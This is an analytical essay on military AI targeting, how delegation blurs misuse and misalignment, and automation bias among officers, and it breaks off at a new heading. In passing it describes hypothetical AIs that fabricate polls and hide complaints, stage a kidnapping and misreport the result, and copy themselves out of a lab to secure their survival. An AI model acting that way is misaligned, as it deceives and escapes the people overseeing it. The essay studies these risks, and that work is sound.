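# How delegating military decisions to automated systems blurs the line between misuse and misalignment

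## What do misuse, misalignment and delegation mean in a military setting?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, rank possible targets and steer weapons. People who study the dangers of AI usually sort them by who is at fault. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Misalignment is when an AI system acts towards ends that the people it should serve did not intend. These categories work best when an investigator can attribute harm to either a person or a machine. Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision, or to shape it so much that the human step rarely changes the outcome, which makes harm harder to attribute.

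Suppose an officer is reviewing a list of sixty buildings that software ranked overnight. The software has labelled the fourth, a warehouse, as an ammunition store. The officer looks at a satellite image, sees lorries and a guarded gate, finds nothing that contradicts the label, and approves the strike. An hour later an aircraft destroys the building, which belonged to a seed merchant and had eleven people working inside. The officer and the commander who had asked for the list both wanted to hit ammunition, and the company had built the software to find it. Nobody wanted this result, though the strike needed both the software's label and the officer's approval.

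### From two kinds of risk to four

In the late 2010s, most writing on AI risk had two categories for such a case, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described misuse risks as those in which people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accident risks as those in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and they added a third perspective, which they called structural, to examine the incentives and competition around a technology.

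One way to classify a case is to ask what would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. If the answer is a change in one user's motives or access, the case looks like misuse. If it is a more careful or more competent engineer, the case looks like an accident. Often, though, the risk would have been much the same whoever held the job. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

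Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Competitive pressure could also lead militaries to adopt autonomous weapons without malice or malfunction. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

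Six years later a large group at Google DeepMind, with Dafoe among them, split the old "accident" box in two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk and give each a "key driver":

- Misuse occurs when a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", and does so "against the intent of the developer". The driver is that "the user is an adversary".
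- Misalignment means that the AI itself "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". The driver is that "the AI is an adversary".
- A mistake is harm that neither the person nor the system aimed at or foresaw. In the DeepMind wording, the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" of a kind the developer did not intend. The driver is a complex world.
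- Structural risk is harm that comes from incentives, competition or organisation, with no single person or system at fault. Shah and colleagues speak of "multi-agent dynamics" and apply a version of the 2019 test: changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The driver is "incentives, culture, etc."

The first two definitions depend on the developer's intent, which suits a company that offers a chatbot to the public. A military system can act for several people or bodies, called its principals: the developer, the state, the commander and the operator. If a government built a system for killing civilians and a soldier used it for that, the soldier would be acting as the developer intended. This would plainly be misuse in the ordinary sense of the word, but not under the DeepMind definition. The developer and the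 customer can also disagree, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) covers one such dispute from February 2026.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a sense they admit is very expansive, covering the system's training as well as the system itself. Behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the model or its training, which researchers could in principle detect from the model's internal activity even if the model could not put it into words. The paper's simplest example is software that rejects loan applicants from minority groups. Harm is a mistake if it has an extrinsic reason, which lies in surroundings that the system has no information about. For example, a chatbot might joke about death to a user who is at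 a funeral.

The seed warehouse could be a case of misalignment or a mistake. Perhaps most buildings with night-time lorry traffic in the training data were arms depots, so the software learned to treat night deliveries as a sign of ammunition. On the DeepMind definition that is probably misalignment, because the faulty shortcut is inside the model, though most people would call it an error. Or perhaps the merchant had leased the building that week and the lease was not in any database the software could access, which would make it a mistake. The officer would have seen the same label in either case.

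Shah and colleagues call their risk areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and use them to group dangers that call for similar remedies. Their paper does not cover mistakes or structural risks, partly because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Military applications are one of two exceptions they give, because competitive pressure, a structural cause, could lead to deployment despite the risks and so produce a mistake.

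### Who wanted the harm, and who carried it out

The four definitions conflate who wanted the harm with who carried out the act that caused it. When a hacker directs an AI system against a power grid, the hacker wants the damage and the system carries out much of the attack. In one of the DeepMind scenarios for misalignment, a city-planning system fabricates polls and hides complaints to get its own plan adopted, so the system both has the aim and carries out the act. An AI agent that burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, causes damage that no one wanted.

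Delegation makes the two answers differ. In the warehouse case, the commander's general aim was to destroy ammunition, and the software flagged this building as containing some. The officer gave approval based on both, and a pilot released the bomb. The wish to destroy something was entirely human, but the choice of target came largely from the software.

Intent to cause harm is not enough to identify misuse in a military setting, because targeting officers routinely intend harm and the law permits much of it. A civilian user who directs a chatbot to help with an attack, by contrast, has already shown a bad purpose. Identifying misuse in the military case also requires knowing whether the person intended this particular harm to these particular people, and whether anyone had the authority to order it. The answer depends on what the person knew when they gave approval, and much of that knowledge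 now comes from the software.

### The steps of a targeting decision

A decision to strike is a series of smaller decisions: finding a possible target, identifying it, approving an attack, striking, and assessing the result. Armed forces divide and name these steps differently, but people informally call the whole sequence the "kill chain". A 2016 Pentagon manual on target development, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, has 230 pages of procedures for identifying and approving targets correctly.

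Software is now used in every step. To find targets, Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them before a conflict begins, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026). The United States runs its targeting workflows on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Maven is in every US regional command. NATO acquired a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), and both sides in Ukraine use AI to help select targets.

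Software for identifying targets increasingly sorts and ranks them as well as detecting them. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* includes an unnamed US official's account of staff giving a generative AI system a list of possible targets. The system ranks them by priority and makes recommendations, taking into account the mission's objectives and where aircraft are, and people then review its output. Maven's older function, by contrast, relies on computer vision. Other tools can help users find reasons to hold back, such as a Palantir application described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that can scan data for signs that civilians are at risk.

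Humans still formally give approval, though Maven also helps move requests up the chain of command. During a strike, software takes over when the radio link fails. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on screen, while the drones could correct their course, pick out targets by onboard vision and detonate without a signal from the pilot, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Phalanx gun, in US naval service since 1980, also automates assessment. It searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and judges whether it has made a kill, all without operator input during the engagement, as Sari (2026) notes.

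A newer development is software that starts a step without being asked. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates each action. Under the revision, AI would launch some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same point to senators, saying "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to CNN. Both statements can be true of the warehouse strike, where the officer made the lethal decision based on the software's description.

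### Levels of human involvement

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends or ranks options for a person to approve. The other common terms describe how much control a person keeps over a system that can itself act. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person steps in. Under full autonomy, it selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene. US directive 3000.09 uses its own labels, which Just Security roughly matches to the loop terms. The weapon examples below also come from Just Security.

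| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Pentagon label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Chooses among the software's recommendations | No strike | None; the directive deals with weapons | Maven |
| Human in the loop | Selects the target or confirms the system's choice | No strike | Semi-autonomous | Altius drone, as reportedly used in the field |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can stop the attack | The strike goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | Altius drone, as its maker has marketed it |
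| Full autonomy | Activates the weapon | The strike goes ahead | Autonomous | Russia's V2U drone, by Ukrainian accounts |

The Altius appears twice because the level depends on policy as much as on engineering. The drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but its users have left the final decision to an operator. The line between the levels is also not sharp. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security discusses a hypothetical drone swarm that arrives twenty minutes later, after the formation has scattered, and questions whether it may hunt the tanks one by one. The swarm would then be choosing individual targets from the group the operator approved.

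There is no agreed standard for how much human involvement is enough. A US Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that US diplomats in 2016 described as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. British doctrine uses the phrase "meaningful human control". These standards were developed for weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has received comparatively little attention. A House committee's defence bill, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, would extend the US directive to mission planning, including software that ranks targets.

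### What depends on the sorting

The categories matter because each calls for a different remedy. Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, which means training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious use, limiting access to vetted users and guarding the model against theft. Punishment may also deter future offenders. Misalignment calls for better oversight during training, training that holds up in new situations, and controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider in case these fail. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged deployment and automatic checks on an action before it takes effect. Structural risks call for shared rules and institutions, which are hardest to build between states because no authority stands above them.

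If the officer had known that the warehouse held seed and had picked it to starve a town, a court martial would be the right response and retraining the software would achieve nothing. If the software had instead learned the shortcut about night deliveries, punishing the officer would leave the shortcut in every copy, and officers in other commands would keep getting the same kind of label. Vetting users would not help either, because vetting would admit an officer like this one.

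Investigators can also use these categories to decide what to examine. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the model, so investigators can assess it for a given input by examining the model alone. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they need to examine how people deployed the model. In the warehouse case, that means examining the orders, the database, the officer's workload and the commander's demand for sixty targets by morning. When a case mixes several categories, Shah and colleagues expect that combining the remedies for each will still be productive, and they leave remedies specific to the mixtures to future work.

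## Why might delegation make the distinction fail?

Some writers on AI risk doubt that misuse and misalignment are worth separating, because they expect most cases to involve both once people hand decisions to machines.

To say that the distinction fails can mean at least three things:

- The concepts are incoherent, so nobody could sort a case even with every fact in hand.
- The concepts are sound, but real cases are mixed.
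- The labels are useless for policy, because knowing which one applies would not change what anyone should do.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a doctor can define pneumonia and heart failure precisely, find that half the patients on a ward have both, and still need to know about each condition to treat those patients.

### Bob buys a business AI

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) starts from a common way of sorting AI disasters by who wanted the bad outcome. A disaster counts as misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it but its makers didn't, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it.

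She then imagines Bob, who is thinking of buying an AI system that plans business strategy. With it his business will thrive, and without it he will struggle. He suspects that if firms carry on like this, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles even when the people in them expect a climate catastrophe. The systems gather resources and influence, and in the end they turn everything in the universe into thriving twenty-first-century businesses, a future Grace considers worthless. Her argument has four steps:

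1. The values that win in the end are those of the AI systems.
2. Bob knowingly chose this, because he preferred it to a long human future in which his business did less well.
3. The outcome needed both a misaligned system and a buyer who was willing to accept the consequences.
4. So it makes little sense to trace the outcome to one party's values, and sorting by whose values won gives no single answer.

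The second step conflates foreseeing an outcome with wanting it. Bob wants a thriving business, and he would presumably be glad to have the human future as well. If misuse means using a system in order to cause harm, Bob is not misusing anything. A comment under the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five finer legal categories: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. Bob only "suspects" what will happen, which sounds like recklessness. Grace later stipulates that people like him chose it knowingly, which is closer to oblique intent.

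Bob's choice also probably makes no difference to the outcome. If he refuses, his business will fail, his competitors will buy the same systems, and the future will otherwise be the same. He might happily agree to a ban that bound everyone. Grace partly concedes this when she says that legislators or the technology's makers may have left the decision to Bob by accident.

The third step is more plausible if it refers to all the buyers together. But then either of two fixes would have worked. Systems that really served their owners would have returned the resources to them, and buyers who cared about the distant future would not have bought systems that kept them. This is a reason to keep both "misuse" and "misalignment", since each points to a different fix. Grace herself writes that the choice needed Bob to be "a misuser" and the AI to be misaligned, which she could not say if the concepts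 were incoherent. Her example supports the claim that real cases involve both.

Bob's military counterpart would be a commander who knows that a target-nominating system overrates weak evidence but adopts it because it finds missile launchers faster than any staff could. That choice need not be malicious or even foolish. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models delegation as a balance between how well an agent's values match those of its principal, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and what actions it has available. Delegating every problem to an agent requires near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs. In a specific context, though, delegating to a significantly misaligned agent can be the best choice for the principal, but in war most of the harm from a wrong nomination falls on other people.

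### Agents and the first instruction

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The talk draws on research he did at OpenAI, and he offered it as a provocation. So far, he says, people have used AI systems as tools. As the systems become agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. It will then behave much like an agent that set out to do the same thing unprompted. The two cases differ only in "the very first bit", and Ngo doubts that this should decide how people divide up threats.

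His technical reason is that many of the same safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. He also argues that what matters for governance is who has the system. States have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, although people usually discuss AI-designed bioweapons as a problem of terrorists misusing open models. If states are the main worry, the right policy on open models might reverse, because states will have capable AI either way and open models could help others defend themselves. The threat from a misaligned system also depends on who has it. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

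Ngo replaces the distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and he thinks most technical and governance work can proceed without finding out. A forum post on *AI-enabled coups* gives his view some support, because its threat models for a small group seizing power with AI carry over largely "like-for-like" to an AI seizing power for itself.

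The premise that the two paths look alike holds best when the agent does exactly what it was told. *What is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which the agent does something else. A group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It tells an AI system to draw up a plan in secret and present it before carrying it out. The system settles on kidnapping an official and decides it needs a trial run, so it has contractors abduct a stranger and lock the person in a rented room, telling the contractors that this is a surprise birthday party. It then reports that the plan would work. The group finds the plan too risky, shuts the system down and erases the logs, unaware that anyone is in the room.

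The author calls this "an accident during misuse". Only the first instruction shows that the group had told the system to wait. Someone who looked only at the system's later behaviour would see a kidnapping and assume that the group had ordered it.

Another scenario in the same post fits Ngo's view better. Testers at a laboratory ask a system to build an autonomous version of itself. It hides its work, copies itself out of the laboratory and begins planning for its own survival. The instruction led to this behavior, though nobody at the laboratory wanted it, and the danger from then on would be much the same if the system had acted unprompted.

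The first instruction probably matters more to an army than to a company with millions of anonymous users. An army's orders come from identifiable people, who can withdraw them and may give fewer unlawful ones if they expect a trial. If the harmful aim came from the system, there is no such person to deter. Ngo is right that a terrorist cell and a ministry of defence call for different policies, so it matters who has the system. But it also matters whether the system obeys them, and this becomes very important when a major military has it.

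Ngo's new category also misses most of what can go wrong in targeting. In the seed warehouse case, neither the officer nor the software is trying to grab power. Ngo designed the category for takeovers, and it may work well there. At most, his argument supports the claim that the misuse and misalignment labels are useless for policy on takeovers.

### What the pair leaves out

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes a similar distinction. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He thinks "accident", the older label that covered misalignment, implies something unpredictable and so excuses the people who built or deployed the system, while "misuse" implies a villain who got exactly what he wanted. Krueger expects the main danger to come from negligence and the incentives behind it, which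 he thinks people will miss if they sort risks into these two categories. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and competition encourages them to cut corners on safety. He later clarified that he objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

Several people who replied to Krueger disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety experts are abandoning "accident" because it implies that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty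 of blame. Krueger thought Shah had a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Using a different word would settle that part of the dispute. Byrnes suggested a test that avoids the word by asking whether, if an AI kills everyone, the people who turned it on wanted that to happen. He finds the question useful because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about people who wanted it. Rob Bensinger instead asks whether the developers intended the bad outcome. In an army, the people who turn a system on are usually not its developers, so the two tests can give different answers about the same strike.

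Bensinger also has a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI that they cannot control, he counts the result as an accident, since their aim doesn't matter if they are completely unable to achieve it. This is reasonable for a takeover, where the outcome is much the same whatever the person wanted. It works less well for a commander who orders a massacre in one village and whose system strikes another village by mistake. Under the rule, this would count as an accident, although the commander set out to kill civilians and civilians died as a result.

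Krueger asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely knowing that it would follow. Suppose a commander knows that one nomination in twenty is wrong and approves all sixty on the list. He can expect three bad strikes but does not seek them, so he arguably intends them, but only in the second sense.

A military example eventually led Byrnes to agree that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for existential risk. In the example, two countries each tell an AI to help them win a war, and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because both systems did what their designers asked, and he would not call either country's conduct misuse. He still saw a "pretty solid" distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Krueger doubted even this distinction,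 since neither country intended human extinction, and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications.

One response is to add categories. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. Their six types are:

- diffusion of responsibility, where no unified group is primarily accountable;
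- effects bigger than the creators expected;
- effects worse than the creators expected;
- willful indifference, where creators foresee harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence and allow it;
- criminal weaponisation;
- state weaponisation.

The category of willful indifference covers much of what Krueger says is missing, and it comes from asking more careful questions about intentions. So his complaint shows that two categories are too few, but both could still be sound. The longer list also fits military cases poorly, because the makers of a targeting system intend it to harm somebody. If someone applied the questions to a single strike, the seed warehouse and a deliberate massacre would both be classed as state weaponisation.

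### Two risks that can move in opposite directions

A good reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that the same measure may reduce one and increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, while an aligned one does what some group of people wants, and that group might use it to dominate everyone else. Work on alignment could therefore help a would-be dictator, who needs a system that reliably carries out plans.

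Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that whether an aligned system disregards some people depends on who belongs to A, the group whose goals it is supposed to share, and not on the meaning of the word "alignment". If A is a small circle, the system gives no weight to anyone outside it, but if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. They also distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match A's goals now, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as A's goals change. Dynamic alignment allows more elaborate misuse because the operators can keep redirecting the system. A targeting system that accepts new criteria from each new commander is closer to dynamic alignment.

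Whether the tradeoff exists is therefore an empirical question, and they think it probably does for several current techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. In representation engineering, researchers change the model's internal activity directly. Both make a system easier to steer, regardless of who is steering it. Designers could use them to give a safe model harmful goals, and a government could force designers to do so.

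This argument only makes sense if there are two risks, since a risk can't be traded off against itself. It is also a problem for Ngo's suggestion that people rarely need to know who is in charge of a coalition, because making the AI more obedient helps if the danger comes from the AI but makes things worse if it comes from the AI's commander.

Misuse and misalignment can still combine. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that partial alignment might be enough to allow a single catastrophic misuse without making the system safe. They also accept that structural risks, such as a race to build autonomous weapons, are not clearly one or the other. Slowing such a race would probably reduce both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their conclusion about current techniques as necessarily speculative.

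### A counterfactual test

One way to check whether a particular case is mixed is to change one thing at a time and ask two questions:

1. Would the harm have happened with a careful, well-meaning operator and the same system?
2. Would it have happened with the same operator and a system that worked as intended?

A careful operator here is someone who wants to avoid unlawful harm and does the checks that time and information allow. A system works as intended if it does what its specification describes and makes no more errors than its developers accept.

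Suppose a commander uses a system that nominates targets, and a strike kills civilians in a building with no military use. The strike could involve misuse, misalignment, both, or neither.

| Careful commander, same system | Same commander, working system | What the harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | The commander's fault |
| Harm | No harm | The system's fault |
| No harm | No harm | Both faults |
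| Harm | Harm | Neither fault by itself |

**Only the commander's fault was necessary.** The commander wants to starve a town and tells the system to look for grain stores, which it finds accurately. This is misuse. A careful commander would not have given the order, and a better system would only have found the stores faster. The test would give the same result if the commander had meant to enter the coordinates of an arms depot and mistyped them. It identifies only whose fault was necessary for the harm, so investigators have to establish intent separately.

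**Only the system's fault was necessary.** The seed warehouse is an example if the system has learned the shortcut about night deliveries and nothing in the file gives the commander a reason to doubt the label. In that case, any careful commander would have approved the strike. This is misalignment or a mistake, depending on why the system made the error.

**Both faults were necessary.** The same system nominates the same warehouse, but the file now includes a second photograph, taken by day, that shows sacks of seed on the loading ramp. The commander, who no longer opens second photographs, approves the strike. It would not have happened if the commander had checked the photograph and rejected the target, or if the system had not used the faulty shortcut. Investigators would therefore leave out one of the causes if they blamed only a system failure or only the commander's negligence.

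The same pattern can involve real misuse. Suppose the commander wants to hurt the people of a village but would not dare to pick a building there himself. The system nominates one, and he approves it even though he can see that the nomination is false, because it gives him an excuse. The strike required both his malice and the false nomination. This is the closest military equivalent to Grace's example.

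**Neither fault was necessary by itself.** Perhaps the commander has a grudge against the merchant and would have added the warehouse to the list by hand, while the system's evidence for it would have fooled anyone. Each fault was enough without the other, so changing only one makes no difference, and the test seems to show that neither caused the strike. Lawyers know this problem, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* discusses a solution that Richard Wright put forward in 1985. He counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both faults are causes under that definition.

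The other possibility is that neither the commander nor the system was at fault. A careful commander with forty seconds per target might have approved the same strike, and a system within its accepted error rate might have nominated the same building. In that case the risk is structural, and the time limit or the accepted error rate needs to change. To tell the two possibilities apart, investigators can ask what would have happened if both the commander and the system had been replaced.

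By the same test, Grace's claim that the disaster needed both misuse and misalignment is true of the buyers as a group but not of Bob alone. If only Bob became careful, his competitors would still buy the systems and the outcome would be the same, but it would change if every buyer became careful. Military investigators also have to choose whether to ask what would have happened with a different commander or what would have happened if all commanders worked differently, because the answers can differ.

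The answers also depend on how careful the imaginary commander is. If he had a whole day for each building, he could have someone telephone the seed merchant, and almost every system failure would count as the commander's failure too. Investigators should therefore set the standard by what people in that job could actually do.

### How often cases are mixed

The available counts are rough and do not come from military cases. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded whether humans or AI systems caused each one. They put 21% of the coded risks under "Other", either because the risk arose from interaction between the two or because its description left the cause unclear, so at most about a fifth explicitly involved interaction. Real cases could involve such interaction more often, since Slattery and colleagues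 found that the frameworks rarely theorised it.

Many real incidents seem easy to sort into misuse or misalignment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, which uses reports from the public AI Incident Database, lists about half of incidents as intentionally caused. Most of those involving malicious actors are cases of fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A language model classified the incidents and reporting is voluntary, so these figures are only indicative. They are also weak evidence about delegation, because someone who makes a deepfake to cheat a pensioner usually takes the important decisions himself.

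When a case mixes misuse and misalignment, people may still settle on one main cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI system cause bank accounts to be hacked. Participants rated the causal roles of the user and the AI system from 0 to 100, and how likely the hacking would have been without each of them.

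When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 on average and the AI's at 62. Yet they thought the hacking would have been about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22). When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack accounts, participants rated the AI's causal role (80) higher than the user's (51).

The ratings also depended on how the AI was described. In another version of the second story, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had again only asked for money. The participants were ordinary people judging a fictional bank theft, and trained military investigators may reason differently. Still, targeting software has many components, and a report that lists each of them could make the commander's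 part look smaller than a report that mentions only "the system".

The labels can remain useful for policy even in mixed cases. When fixing either fault would have stopped a strike, an army must consider both to see that it has a choice. Choosing the easier fix is risky, though. Ordering commanders to open every photograph would have saved the people in the warehouse, but the system could still mistake night deliveries for ammunition, and next time there may be no second photograph to open.

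## How readily do people defer to automated recommendations?

The commander who no longer opened second photographs was showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. How common this bias is affects who counts as at fault, because the standard for a careful commander depends on what people in that job can actually do. If most competent officers stop checking after a few weeks with accurate software, another commander probably would not have saved the warehouse.

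### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The commander who approved the warehouse strike despite the photograph of seed sacks made a commission error. If software meant to warn of civilian sites missed a clinic next door, and the commander overlooked the ambulances in the picture because no warning appeared, he would be making an omission error.

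Much of the research goes back to an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The students without the computer performed better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the response rates of the aided students did not come close to theirs. The participants were not pilots, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of errors in aviation and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

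Software can also mislead a commander without causing either error. In classic automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with a workflow that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Even a commander who is alert to automation bias cannot choose an option that the workflow has already removed.

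### Why people stop checking

An officer with sixty buildings to review has limited attention for checking each one. People like mental shortcuts, a preference that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a strong predictor of automation bias. Accepting a recommendation that is usually right is a very good shortcut. People are more tempted to defer when a recommendation is hard to check independently, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes about doctors. An officer can open a second photograph in seconds, but might need a day to find out who leased a warehouse last week.

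People also learn to trust a machine that works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked two hundred labels and found them all correct can reasonably conclude that checking rarely changes anything, and may have stopped checking by the time a label is wrong.

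Another proposed cause is that people relax when someone or something else shares the responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automation had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). This is consistent with each person relying on the other or on the machine, but it would also happen if both people had the same habits. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people can learn to question a message more easily than to question the lack of one.

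The evidence is mixed on whether making people feel responsible helps, as it should if shared blame is part of the problem. In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make "glass-cockpit" pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots might do both anyway.

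Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of the behaviour it describes, because it suggests that users trust the machine too much and need training or new procedures. They argue that several mechanisms can produce this behaviour, and that training does not address all of them.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the strongest recent test of whether future officers follow wrong advice, an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries.

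Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Once they answered, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

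In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to find the right answer without help. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of the public switched to the wrong answer, compared with 8.3% of the cadets. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it.

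Both rates probably understate how often people deferred to the AI, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake and so had no answer to change. The same problem affects the study's measure of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups. But the number of rounds in their count is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser, so in many of these "rejections" the participant was probably right from the start and the AI agreed.

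The cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true. The experiment did not measure omission errors, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the 2022 survey, which had 9,000 participants in total, to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% as scores rose, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand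 it. However, their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them less careful.

### Random advice about whom to kill

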